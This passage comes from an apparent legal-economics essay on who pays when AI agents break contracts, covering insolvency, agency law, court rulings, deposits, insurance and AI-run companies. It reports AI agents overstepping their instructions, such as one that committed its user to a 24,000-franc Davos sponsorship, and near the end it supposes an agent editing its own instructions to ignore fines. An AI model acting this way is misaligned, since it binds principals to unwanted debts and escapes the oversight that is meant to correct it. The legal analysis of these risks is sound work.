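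Ganuza and Gomez report that Boyd and Ingberman recommended punitive damages in 1994 for some kinds of accident where the injurer might be unable to pay. But an award above the actual loss can add to deterrence only if the party has something left after paying ordinary damages. A seller with 10 that owes damages of 4 still has 6 to lose. The seller in the example owes 50, so ordinary damages take everything it has and a larger award would take nothing more.

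### Untraceable sellers and insolvent sellers

Summers used "disappearing defendant" both for people who escape being sued and for people who can't pay, and later writers often treated Shavell's term "judgment proof" as a synonym. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan instead call injurers "disappearing" if nobody brings them to court, even if the victim could easily find them. They call injurers "judgment-proof" if they don't pay the full award.

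A low chance of being sued reduces expected liability by the same proportion for every loss, whereas a shortage of assets caps liability and leaves it unchanged for losses below the cap. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that statutes can also cap liability, as they do for oil companies and nuclear operators. A contract clause limiting a rich seller's damages to 10 would affect its incentives in the same way as having only 10, although the buyer would have agreed to the clause.

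In the model that Summers and Shavell used, an injurer takes the same care whether it faces a 30% chance of paying $100,000 or a certainty of paying no more than $30,000, because it looks only at averages and both come to $30,000. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that this is true only if care affects the probability of an accident and not its size, and only if spending on care leaves the injurer's assets unchanged.

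Sellers can often affect the size of a buyer's loss. Suppose the seller in the example has decided to break its contract and could spend 5 to warn the buyer early enough to cut the buyer's loss from 50 to 20. A seller with assets of 10 pays 10 whether or not it warns the buyer, so it has no reason to spend the 5. A seller with ample assets and an enforcement probability of 0.3 reduces its expected payment from 15 to 6 by warning the buyer, so it will spend the 5 to save 9.

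The two kinds of seller also differ when they have many contracts. If a seller with 10 already owes 50 to one buyer, it loses nothing more by breaking its contracts with other buyers, because it already stands to lose all 10 to the first. A seller that buyers trace three times in ten expects to pay another 15 for each further breach, as long as its money lasts. One AI agent can make many contracts for the same principal, so a single large debt can remove the deterrent against breaking any of them.

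The pattern reverses for small losses. If a breach costs the buyer 8, a seller with assets of 10 who is certain to face enforcement must pay the full 8, and so has the right incentives. A rich seller who faces enforcement with probability 0.3 expects to pay only 2.4.

An insolvent injurer may even spend too much on precautions, as Miceli and Segerson explain, citing a 1990 result by T. Randolph Beard. The victim can't collect money that the injurer has already spent, so each dollar of precaution costs the injurer only 1 − *p*(*x*) on average, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident. A seller close to insolvency might pay too much for express delivery for the same reason. Shavell had avoided this complication by assuming that care takes effort, such as a driver's attention, and not money, and he criticised Summers for overlooking the complication. Since some insolvent injurers take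 too much care and injurers who often escape liability take too little, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that the two problems can partly offset each other.

When lawsuits cost money, however, a shortage of assets also makes enforcement less likely. In Miceli and Segerson's model, a victim sues only if the injurer's remaining assets exceed the legal costs of both sides, because the injurer pays its own lawyer first. If each side in the example has legal costs of 6, a seller with assets of 10 would have 4 left after paying its lawyer, and the buyer would have to spend 6 to collect it. The buyer therefore doesn't sue. The seller's expected payment falls from 10 to zero, so it loses nothing by breaking the contract, even though the buyer knows who the seller is and could easily prove the claim.

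### Assets that creditors cannot reach

A principal can be well off and still have little that a buyer can collect. In *The Judgment-Proof Society*, Gilles (2006) argues that most Americans without liability insurance are largely judgment-proof against claims big enough to be worth suing over, mainly because of legal protections rather than poverty. State and federal laws shelter much of their income, homes, trusts and retirement savings from creditors, and bankruptcy can cancel many of the debts that remain. Gilles writes about people who injure others, but he notes that these rules also protect them against other creditors. A buyer whose contract was broken by an individual's AI agent would face many of the same obstacles.

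Gilles treats being judgment-proof as a matter of degree. A person with $20,000 can pay a $10,000 claim in full, but is 80% judgment-proof against a $100,000 claim and 98% against a $1 million claim. He illustrates the effect on care with a homeowner who could spend $90 on clearing snow and ice to remove a 1% chance of a $20,000 injury. This prevents $200 of harm on average, but a homeowner with less than $9,000 in collectible assets expects to lose less than $90 in damages and may not clear the ice.

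He also estimates that claims below about $5,000 are usually too small to justify a lawsuit. A person with $20,000 in collectible assets therefore faces no real threat from claims under $5,000. Between $5,000 and $20,000, the threat is roughly proportional to the claim, and above $20,000 it weakens relative to the claim as claims grow. Damages act as a price only in the middle range, which does not exist for a person with less than $5,000 in collectible assets.

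Gilles made these estimates two decades ago, and they apply to individuals in the United States, not companies. They still show why *A* in the formula should count only what a buyer could collect. Someone who runs a trading agent from home may own a house and a pension worth far more than the contract and still have an *A* close to zero.

### Whether losing money deters an AI agent

Mitja Kovač has applied the theory to AI, though mainly to accidents. *Judgement-Proof Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) examines what happens to tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as careless injury, when machines make decisions and the damages go unpaid. In a later article, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021), the parties that cannot pay are the people and companies involved with the AI. If an AI system develops in ways its designers didn't intend, it may cause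 more harm than these people and companies can pay for, so the threat of damages may not make them careful enough. Kovač recommends safety rules that apply before any harm occurs and opposes giving AI systems legal personality.

Safety rules of this kind are harder to write for contracts. A regulator can require a machine to have an emergency stop, but it can't tell in advance which of a seller's contracts will be worth keeping. A rule that the seller must always deliver would prevent both the sale at 120 and the sale at 180, unless the buyer agreed to release the seller.

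All of these models also assume that the decision-maker minds losing money. In Shavell's model, an injurer's utility always increases with its wealth. Without that assumption, neither a larger award nor more assets would give the injurer a reason to take care.

People and companies nearly always satisfy this assumption, but an AI agent may not. An agent's goals depend on its training and its instructions. If its principal tells it to maximise the business's profit after all costs, the agent has a reason to count expected damages, even though the money isn't its own. If the principal tells it to maximise this week's sales, the agent chooses 120 over 100 without counting a judgment that arrives two years later. It behaves as if *q* were zero, even if its principal is rich, well known and certain to pay.

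An agent that doesn't value money for its own sake might still avoid losing it. A charity has no owners to enrich, but it dislikes paying damages because it needs the money for its work. An AI agent that has to buy computing time or materials to reach its goals would have a similar reason to protect its budget. The more the agent expects to need the money later, the stronger this reason is. If its task ends when the item is sold, it will have no further use for the money.

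Shavell suggests criminal penalties, notably imprisonment, for people who would not be deterred by losing their assets. A court can't imprison software, so with an AI agent both financial and criminal penalties have to fall on the people behind it. Damages can still change what the agent does if those people respond to them. A principal that has just paid 50 in damages over a sale that earned it 20 has good reason to instruct the agent to count damages before it accepts the next offer.

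## The case that the principal's liability is enough

Most employees could not pay the damages for breach of one of their employer's larger contracts. A supermarket's tomato buyer who wrongly cancels a $300,000 order may have only a few thousand dollars in savings. This rarely matters to the grower, who contracted with the supermarket and can sue it. Businesses have long dealt with each other through people who could not cover the losses they caused, and damages have still worked as a remedy because the employer, which had more money, owed them.

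The same argument applies to AI agents. An airline or a supermarket chain that replaces its clerks with AI agents can pay for an ordinary breach as easily as it could before.

### How an agent's act binds the principal

Under the law of agency, a human agent can commit a principal through actual or apparent authority. An agent has actual authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on the principal's words or conduct. An agent has apparent authority if the principal's conduct leads the counterparty to reasonably believe that the agent may make the deal, even if the principal has privately forbidden it. Suppose the supermarket tells its buyer never to spend more than $100,000 on one order, but tells growers only that she buys its tomatoes. She has no actual authority to order $300,000 worth, but she probably has apparent authority, so the supermarket must honour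 the order.

If she had neither kind of authority, the grower could usually claim its loss from her, because a person who makes a contract in someone else's name ordinarily guarantees that they have authority to do so. An AI agent can't give an enforceable guarantee, so if a court finds that the principal did not authorise the contract, the counterparty may have no claim against anyone.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which 49 American states have enacted, covers automated contracts. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing, and an electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Whose contract it is depends on section 9, which attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The official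 comments treat the program as a tool whose user answers for the results.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law addressed attribution more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which has legal force only in countries that enact it. The parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they don't, an action counts as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose. But a party can't rely on an action if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the party knew, or should have known, that the other side did not expect it. If a seller's agent offers an item worth 150 for 1 instead of 100, the buyer probably can't hold the seller to that price, but probably could if the agent had offered it for 90.

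### Rulings from Canada, China and the United States

The Canadian airline case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could apply for the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights between Vancouver and Toronto for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

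The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract. Negligent misrepresentation means carelessly giving someone false information on which they reasonably rely. Damages for it put the customer where they would have been without the false statement, so the amount can differ from expectation damages. Here the two sums are probably the same, because Rivers compared what Moffatt had paid with the reduced fare. The ruling also has limited weight as a precedent. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. In a message to a legal mailing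 list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a different result in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user false information about a university campus and then promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. City News Service quotes the court as ruling that AI "lacks the capacity for civil rights" and so cannot express a legal intention. According to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, the court also held that AI cannot act as an agent or representative.

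The two outcomes are easier to reconcile than the reasoning behind them. A customer can reasonably believe that an airline's chatbot is authorised to explain the airline's refunds, but hardly that a general chatbot is authorised to commit its developer's money. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports that the judges also relied on the fact that the AI had not been authorised to make binding promises. If the ruling rests on that ground, it would not protect a shop that sets up an AI agent to sell its goods. China's E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, already holds businesses to contracts they make through automated systems.

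In August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled in a case in which Amazon accused Perplexity of using an AI shopping assistant to enter its computers without permission. Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) reports that the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and found that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's site. This is consistent with treating the user as the one who acts, but the case concerned computer-access statutes, and the judges left open the possibility of contract claims. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* adds that the result depended on technical details, since Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. None of these three rulings decides who pays when an AI agent breaks a contract.

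### Why it helps to make the employer pay

Alan Sykes gave the economic argument in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984). Vicarious liability is a tort rule that makes one person, usually an employer, pay for another's wrong. In contract cases the principal is normally a party to the contract and owes the damages directly, but the incentives are similar.

If an employee could pay for any loss, it would matter little whether the law held the employee or the employer liable, because an employee who had to pay would ask for higher wages or a promise that the employer would cover the loss. The rule matters when the employee can't pay. Suppose the seller in the earlier example has an employee with savings of 10, who sells the promised item to the rival for 120. If only the employee were liable, the employer and employee together would gain 20 and lose 10, so both would be happy to repeat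 the sale. If the employer were liable, they would lose 50, and the employer would have a reason to forbid the sale. Employer liability also affects the size of the business, because a firm that doesn't pay for the losses it causes will look more profitable than it is and grow too large.

Sykes recognised that holding an employer liable can make an employee less careful, because an employer who can't see how careful the employee is may not be able to pass the loss back to them. This drawback largely disappears with an AI agent, which never had any liability of its own, so in that respect the case for principal liability is stronger for software than for people.

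In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin recommend judging AI systems by objective standards, because much of the law depends on what a person intended and a program may have no intentions. They argue that people should not be able to get "a reduced duty of care" by using an AI agent in place of a human one (quoted in Kolt, *Governing AI Agents*, 2026). Contract law needs little change to follow this advice. Courts already ask what a reasonable counterparty would have understood, and a seller who fails to deliver owes the same damages whether they never meant to deliver or forgot.

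Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also opposes a new legal regime. He examines tort law and concludes that AI mostly resembles traditional products, so targeted changes are enough. He expects the main difficulties with very complex systems and with systems that mostly benefit people other than those who would pay for the harm. He distinguishes people who choose to rely on AI, such as the driver of an autonomous car, from people who don't know that it affects them, such as some hospital patients. A counterparty may be in either position, because it chose to make the contract but may have thought it was dealing with a person.

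Kolt is less confident that existing law is enough. He agrees that people and companies should be liable, and suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. But he warns against applying agency law mechanically. Liability for an agent's torts often depends on how much control the principal had, so a company could reduce its liability by supervising its AI less. In contract, the principal's liability depends on authority instead of control, but a principal might still benefit from giving vague instructions.

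### When the agent exceeds its instructions

Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) takes the story from a New York Times report.

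If the organisers had sued for the whole sum, the result would have depended on the court's approach. Heyneman had probably not given the agent actual authority to agree to the sponsorship. A court that treated the agent as a tool might hold him to the deal because he chose to use the agent. A court looking for apparent authority would ask what he had done to make the organisers think that the agent could commit him to such a sum. Under the UN model law, he would avoid being bound by the deal only if he could not reasonably have expected it and the organisers knew or should have known that he didn't expect it.

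Yao, who writes about tort, would start by checking the log of the exchange between user and agent to see whether the agent ever asked Heyneman to approve the sponsorship. This test is sensible, but the evidence will often be missing. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent may pick a non-refundable fare and add insurance, and often no record separates what the customer allowed from what the agent chose. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes the same difficulty for banks, which may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The counterparty is worse off still, because the principal or the software's supplier usually holds any log.

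Uncertainty about authority also weakens deterrence. Suppose the seller has a 30% chance of convincing a court that its agent had no authority to promise the item. The damages it expects to pay fall from 50 to 35, so it would gain by selling to a rival for 140, even though the item is worth 150 to the original buyer.

Some sellers solve the problem by contract. PYMNTS reports that retailers such as Target treat an agent's choices as the customer's own, which puts the risk on the customer. Stern and Greenwood argue in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that, whatever the contract says, section 10(2) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets customers reverse an agent's mistaken purchase if nothing in the process let them catch the error. But the section covers errors that a person makes in dealing with *another* person's electronic agent, so it may not help a customer whose own agent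 ordered 100 mugs instead of one.

### What the software's supplier pays

According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a principal that has paid damages will usually recover little from the company that supplied the agent. Suppliers typically provide the software "as is", exclude lost profits and cap their total liability at the fees the customer paid. Under such a cap, if a shop pays $600 for an agent that wrongly cancels its orders, and the shop owes its own suppliers $50,000 as a result, it can recover at most $600. Stern and Greenwood found that many providers of AI models also place a great deal of liability on the businesses that build agents with them.

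These caps don't reduce what the principal owes, because the counterparty never agreed to them. They matter mainly because the supplier can often do the most to prevent the breach. The shop can change the agent's instructions, but only the supplier or the model's developer can retrain it. A $600 cap gives them little financial reason to do so for this customer's sake.

Suppliers still have a reason to make reliable agents, since a shop that expects to pay for an agent's mistakes should pay less for an agent that makes many. If customers knew how often each product failed, prices would reflect reliability, much as Markovits and Schwartz expect sellers to charge for stronger remedies, and suppliers would have the same incentive that liability would give them. But customers seldom know, because one shop sees a handful of failures while the supplier may see thousands. Kolt also notes that outsiders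 have little information about how developers design and test their systems. Clifford Chance advises customers with expensive or custom-built systems to negotiate for higher liability caps, but a small shop buying a standard product probably can't do that.

A cap can also hurt the counterparty when the principal is short of money. Suppose a seller has 10 and owes a buyer 50. If the seller could recover 50 from its supplier, that claim would be an asset available to its creditors, and the seller could pay the buyer. If the seller's contract with the supplier caps the claim at 5, the buyer can collect no more than 15.

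### Companies that arrange to have few assets

Employer liability doesn't help if the employer is also judgment-proof, and some companies make themselves so on purpose. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) begins with New York taxis in the 1990s. A licence to run a cab was worth about $275,000, but people injured by cabs often could not collect damages because owners had borrowed against their licences, and a secured lender has first claim on the collateral. Large fleets also split into small companies with two or three licences each.

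In an example from Che and Spier, an owner borrows $300 to buy a licence and will earn another $200 from the business. An accident would cause $1,000 of harm. The owner can spend $18 worth of effort to reduce the probability of an accident from 20% to 10%, which would prevent $100 of expected harm.

| How the owner borrows | What a victim can collect | Does the owner make the effort? |
|---|---|---|
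| $300, with the lender paid before victims | $200 | Yes |
| $300, with victims paid before the lender | $500 | No |
| $500, with the lender paid before victims and the extra $200 already spent | $0 | No |

In the second row, the lender might lose its money to victims, so it charges more interest, which leaves the owner with at most $167 to lose in an accident instead of $200. Reducing the risk by ten percentage points is then worth only $16.70 to the owner, less than the effort costs. Che and Spier therefore propose repaying lenders before victims only up to a fixed limit, here $300, and repaying any further loans after the victims. This would keep interest low without letting the owner borrow against everything.

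Lynn LoPucki argued in *The Death of Liability* (1996) that businesses in general could escape liability by putting their assets beyond the reach of courts. A company can do this by pledging its assets to lenders, keeping them in a separate company or moving them abroad. LoPucki expected computers to make these arrangements cheaper.

James J. White replied in 1998 that the finances of public companies showed little sign of this, and Steven Schwarcz argued in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing* (1999) that it would rarely make business sense. LoPucki published responses to both. The studies that Che and Spier cite had mixed results. One attributes a 20% rise in the number of small corporations between 1967 and 1980 to large companies outsourcing risky work. Another finds that oil companies responded to greater liability by keeping more of their operations in-house.

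White's reply is persuasive for large companies, which need buildings, equipment and a good credit record. It is less so for the small companies that AI agents make possible. Even the smallest taxi company needed a cab and a licence, but a company that resells goods online through an AI agent may need only a software subscription and a bank account. Even without clever financing, such a company can have almost nothing for creditors to take.

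Che and Spier write about accident victims, who can't choose who injures them. A party to a contract, however, can refuse to deal with a company that looks too poor to pay, or can insist on delivery before payment. These options help a bank lending millions or a factory placing a yearly order. They help much less with a $40 purchase, because checking the seller's finances would cost more than the purchase is worth.

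### What a solvent principal can foresee and control

Even a principal that always pays damages can prevent a breach only by changing what its agent does. With an employee, it can offer a bonus or threaten dismissal. These incentives may not work on an AI agent, which may not care about losing money. Kolt warns against training agents to value their own money, since this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Disloyalty is the main worry with human agents, but AI agents often fail because they can't do the task.

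Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* reports that in 2026 a Toronto car dealer's chatbot, Quinn, offered a customer C$27,162.79 for his car. The dealer withdrew the offer, saying that the real one was C$20,000, but honoured the original after a broadcaster called. Its sales manager said that nobody had programmed Quinn to negotiate contracts, and that after an employee's miscommunication it had wrongly given the amount the customer owed on his loan as the dealer's offer. The dealer responded to the cost by saying that only human employees would make such offers from then on, but it did so only after a mistake it had not foreseen.

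Kolt notes that a principal is generally liable in tort for carelessness only if the harm was foreseeable, and he questions whether that limit suits AI agents. Contract liability is usually strict, so the buyer gets its money even if the seller could not have foreseen the agent's mistake. But the seller can't take precautions against a mistake it doesn't expect.

Suppose a seller's agent handles 1,000 contracts a year and in ten of them wrongly sells the item to a rival for 120. Each wrongful sale brings in an extra 20 but costs 50 in damages, so the seller loses 300 a year. A check that would prevent half of these sales is worth 150 to the seller. It is also worth 150 to all the parties together, because each wrongful sale wastes 30. The seller will buy the check if it costs 100 but not if it costs 200, and both decisions are efficient. If the seller believes there is only one wrongful sale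 a year, it values the check at 15 and doesn't buy it at either price.

A principal that pays for every breach will eventually notice the expense, and can then buy the check or use the agent less. Closer monitoring could reveal the problem sooner, but people can't easily watch agents that work much faster than they do, and Kolt points out that AI systems used to monitor other AI systems may fail in the same ways. A principal may also prefer not to look for breaches, because if only three in ten of these breaches end in an order to pay, they are profitable on average, and finding out about them would give the seller no financial reason to stop.

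## The case for putting money behind the agent

Before agreeing to a contract, a buyer can ask the seller to set money aside in case of a breach, whereas a pedestrian can't ask every driver on the road to do the same in case of an accident. If the seller has no assets that a court could seize, this money can serve the purpose that damages normally serve.

A buyer who doubts that a seller can pay damages can also refuse to deal with it or offer a lower price, which gives the seller a reason to become safer. For this reason Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes that laws requiring firms to hold assets or insurance tend to be undesirable when the people a firm might harm are its own customers. He adds that this depends on what customers know about the risk and the firm's assets.

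A lower price compensates the buyer for part of the risk, but it also makes breach more tempting, whereas security gives the seller something to lose by breaching.

### Deposits, escrow and bonds

Suppose again that a seller's AI agent has promised an item for 100 to a buyer who values it at 150. The seller has no assets that a court could reach. Before the buyer agrees to the contract, the seller deposits 50 with a third party, who will pay the buyer's damages from it if the item doesn't arrive. Assume for now that the buyer is certain to claim.

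The seller now has as much to lose as a rich one, so its agent breaks the contract only if a rival offers more than 150. It still delivers to the buyer if the rival offers 120, but at 180 it sells to the rival and the buyer gets 50 in damages.

With a deposit of 20, the seller breaks the contract for any offer above 120. If a rival offers 130, the seller gains 30 on the price and forfeits the deposit of 20. The buyer receives 20 of the 50 it has lost, and the item goes to the rival, who values it at 20 less than the buyer does.

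In escrow, the buyer pays the price to a third party, who passes it on to the seller after delivery. This protects the buyer's 100, but it doesn't cover the extra 50 that the item was worth to the buyer.

| Arrangement | The seller breaks the contract if a rival offers more than | Buyer's loss from breach |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays in advance, no security | 0 | 150 |
| Buyer pays into escrow | 100 | 50 |
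| Buyer pays on delivery, seller deposits 20 | 120 | 30 |
| Buyer pays on delivery, seller deposits 50 | 150 | 0 |

A deposit of more than 50 does not harm incentives if the seller gets back what is left after damages. If the contract instead makes the seller forfeit an entire deposit of 80, the seller will refuse an offer of 170 that it should accept, unless the buyer agrees to release the seller from the contract for a smaller sum.

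A deposit makes it easier to collect damages, but it doesn't by itself make a claim more likely. If only three in ten breaches end in an order to pay, a seller with a deposit of 50 will still accept any offer above 115. The parties can avoid this by agreeing that the third party keeps the deposit until the buyer confirms delivery. The seller then has to go to court if there is a dispute, but a dishonest buyer can refuse to confirm a delivery that arrived unless the seller pays. A carrier's delivery record can settle such a dispute over a parcel, but it is less help with a dataset that arrives on time with one record in fifty missing.

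A seller can also buy a bond, which is a promise by another company, the surety, to pay the buyer if the seller doesn't. The surety can then claim the money back from the seller. A bond saves the seller from tying up the full 50, and the surety is usually better than the buyer at judging whether a seller is reliable. But a surety can't recover anything from a seller that owns nothing, so it will probably charge such a seller a high fee or ask it for a deposit.

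### What the security costs

An AI agent can have thousands of contracts open at once. If a seller has 10,000 open contracts and deposits 50 for each, it ties up 500,000. At an interest rate of 5%, this costs 25,000 a year, or 2.50 for a contract that stays open for a year and about 0.21 for one that stays open for a month.

Whether the deposit is worth its cost depends on how often a better offer arrives. Suppose, as before, that rivals' offers are equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. When a rival appears, a seller that has to pay full damages produces 12.5 more value on average than a seller that pays nothing. If a rival appears for one contract in ten, the deposit is worth 1.25 per contract, which is more than it costs if the contract stays open for less than six months.

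These sums leave out the deposit's value to buyers, who might refuse to deal with the seller without it. They also leave out what a young business could have earned with the money, which may be far more than 5%. A supermarket chain doesn't face this cost, because buyers already trust it to pay. The expense therefore falls mainly on small and new sellers, including those that would have kept every contract anyway.

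A seller could save money by using one fund to back all its contracts. If it expects to break 100 of its 10,000 contracts in a year and owe 50 for each, a fund of 20,000 would cover four times the expected damages. But 400 breaches would use it up, and the seller would then have nothing more to lose by breaking the other 9,600.

### Why poor sellers buy too little insurance

A seller who buys insurance pays a premium, and the insurer pays the buyer. Shavell showed in 1986 why parties with few assets may not want insurance. If someone with $30,000 buys full cover against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have had to bear. For a seller with assets of 10 that might owe 50, the share is 80%.

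In his model, a party that cares only about its average wealth buys no insurance if its assets are smaller than the possible loss. A party that dislikes risk also buys none if its assets are below a certain level. The sellers with the fewest assets, which buyers have most reason to worry about, are therefore the least likely to buy insurance voluntarily.

A law could make insurance compulsory, but the effect on care would depend on whether insurers can observe it. In Shavell's model, if insurers can observe care and charge careful customers less, compulsory full cover leads to the efficient level of care. If they can't, a fully insured party takes no care, because the insurer pays for every accident and the premium is the same however careful the party is. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant. The utility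 might skip extra inspections that it would have paid for if its own $200 million had been at risk.

An insurer can observe some of the precautions taken with an AI agent. It can test the agent before selling cover, require it to check the stock before promising an item, and ask for its logs after a breach. But the insurer can't easily see whether the principal later changes the agent's instructions.

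Deliberate breaches are harder to insure than mistakes. If an insurer covered them in full and never raised the premium, the seller's agent would accept any offer above 100, since the insurer would pay the buyer's 50 in damages. For this reason, insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing. Ordinary business liability policies also exclude much of what a firm owes for breaking its own contracts. When an AI agent sells a promised item to a rival, the insurer may struggle to tell whether the agent misread the stock list or decided that the rival's offer was better.

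### Minimum assets or compulsory cover

A law could bar anyone with too few assets from an activity instead of requiring insurance. In 1986 Shavell called such a rule undiscriminating, because it excludes people who could pay for the average harm they cause but not for the worst case. His 2005 paper compares this rule with required insurance.

The paper first considers a minimum-asset rule on its own and shows that the best minimum is always lower than the full harm. People whose assets are only slightly below the harm behave almost as well as people who could pay for all of it, so letting them take part does very little damage. A stricter rule would also exclude some of them who have good reasons to take part.

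Compulsory insurance can let in people whom a minimum-asset rule would needlessly keep out. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 100, however careful people are. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from it and one-third would gain 15. The expected harm is 10, so only those who would gain 15 should take part. The best minimum-asset rule requires assets of 50, which keeps out the people who would gain 5 but also anyone with less than 50 who would gain 15. Compulsory cover of 100 costs 10, so anyone with at least 10 can afford it, and only people who would gain 15 would choose to buy it.

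The best insurance rule always does better than the best minimum-asset rule if insurers can observe care, but either rule may be better if they can't. One reason is that paying the premium leaves the customer with less to lose, and so with less reason to be careful. Someone with $200,000 who could be liable for $1 million stands to lose all $200,000 without insurance. If they pay $30,000 for a policy covering half the liability, they have only $170,000 left to lose.

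Shavell wrote about accidents, but his doubts about using a legal requirement to protect a firm's own customers apply to most contracts. A firm buying a year's supply of steel, for example, can ask for a bond even if no law requires one. The case for a legal requirement is stronger when buyers can't find out what a seller owns, or when a purchase is too small to make checking worthwhile.

### What insurers offer for AI

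Insurers have begun to sell cover for AI and to exclude it from other policies. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and several insurers at Lloyd's of London introduced a policy for companies whose AI tools make costly mistakes. It pays if a tool performs worse than it did when the insurers assessed it. An agent that wrongly breaks ten contracts in every thousand from its first day would therefore not trigger a payment, although one that got much worse might. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, for use from January 2026. A company's existing policy may therefore not cover its AI agent.

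Insurers might make AI agents more reliable by charging less for well-designed ones. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt this because of what happened with cyber insurance. Cyber insurers struggled to collect good data on which precautions prevented losses, and the methods of attack kept changing. Their policies paid for many losses but improved customers' security less than people had hoped. AI agents present similar difficulties, since a developer may replace the model behind an agent several times in a year, and last year's claims may be of little use in predicting the new model's losses.

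The essayist soniafpearson adds in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that insurance premiums depend on a customer's record of losses. If an agent can drop its legal identity after a claim and return under a new one, it also drops its bad record, so deductibles and higher premiums would have little effect.

### Companies for AI agents to run

Deposits and insurance policies usually cover one contract or one kind of loss. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose putting an AI agent's whole business at risk in *How to Count AIs*. They would create a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", that humans own and AI systems run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name. The law would require it to disclose its owners and publicly record any change of ownership.

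An AI system acting for an A-corp would have to present a digital certificate that only that A-corp can produce. A counterparty could check the certificate against a public registry in a fraction of a second. The AI system in charge could also give other systems limited permissions, called tokens. One token might let an agent read the company's settings but spend nothing, and another might allow purchases of up to $100. The registry could publish these limits, so a deal above the limit would fail the check.

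This would settle many disputes about authority when an agent exceeds its instructions. Anything an AI system does with a valid certificate would count as the A-corp's act, and the A-corp could not argue afterwards that the system had gone too far. If the agent that agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship in Davos had held a token limited to 1,000 francs, the organisers would have known they had no deal. A token shows what an agent may promise, but not whether the A-corp can pay. An A-corp with 10 in the bank could authorise its agent to make a promise worth 10,000.

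The owners would normally lose no more than their stake in the company. Arbel and colleagues defend this limit partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps and partly because owners often can't prevent what their AI systems do. Courts could still make the owners pay if they had put too little money into the company, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. They leave open the possibility of unlimited liability if the limit turns out to be too lenient.

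### Why an AI manager might care about the company's money

Arbel and colleagues argue that making humans liable is not enough. They compare it to a law that could punish only Walmart if a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage. The company often couldn't have known what the employee was planning, but the employee could have chosen not to commit the crime. They think the people behind AI agents will often be in Walmart's position, because nobody can review every decision an agent makes without losing the benefit of having one.

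The argument for holding AI systems themselves liable starts from their need for resources. An AI system can't run without computing power, and it usually needs money or other property to achieve its goals. An A-corp, a company managed by AI systems, owns the resources its managers use. If the managers break a contract, a court takes some of the company's property, which leaves them less able to achieve their goals. A manager that reasons well will take this loss into account even if it has no respect for the law, feels no fear and doesn't enjoy being rich.

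The managers would also have reason to control the AI systems below them. If a manager gave the certificate to a system with different goals, that system could spend the company's money or run up debts, and the law would treat its acts as the company's own. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to grant small permissions first and larger ones as trust grows. A company whose managers often chose badly would run out of money and computing power and disappear, so the companies that survived would tend to be better run.

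This reasoning applies better to an agent that runs a shop for years than to one whose task ends when it sells the item. The survival argument also relies on a process that takes time, and buyers bear the losses of the badly run companies in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to changing penalties. It shows only that models can take penalties into account when told about them, and the theory requires more than that.

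An agent might also be able to stop caring about money. As soniafpearson points out, an agent that can edit its own instructions could add a line telling it to ignore fines. According to the essay, this would probably not be easy for an agent that needs money to reach its goals, since an agent that ignored its losses would soon be unable to pay for anything.

### Property and contract rights for AI systems

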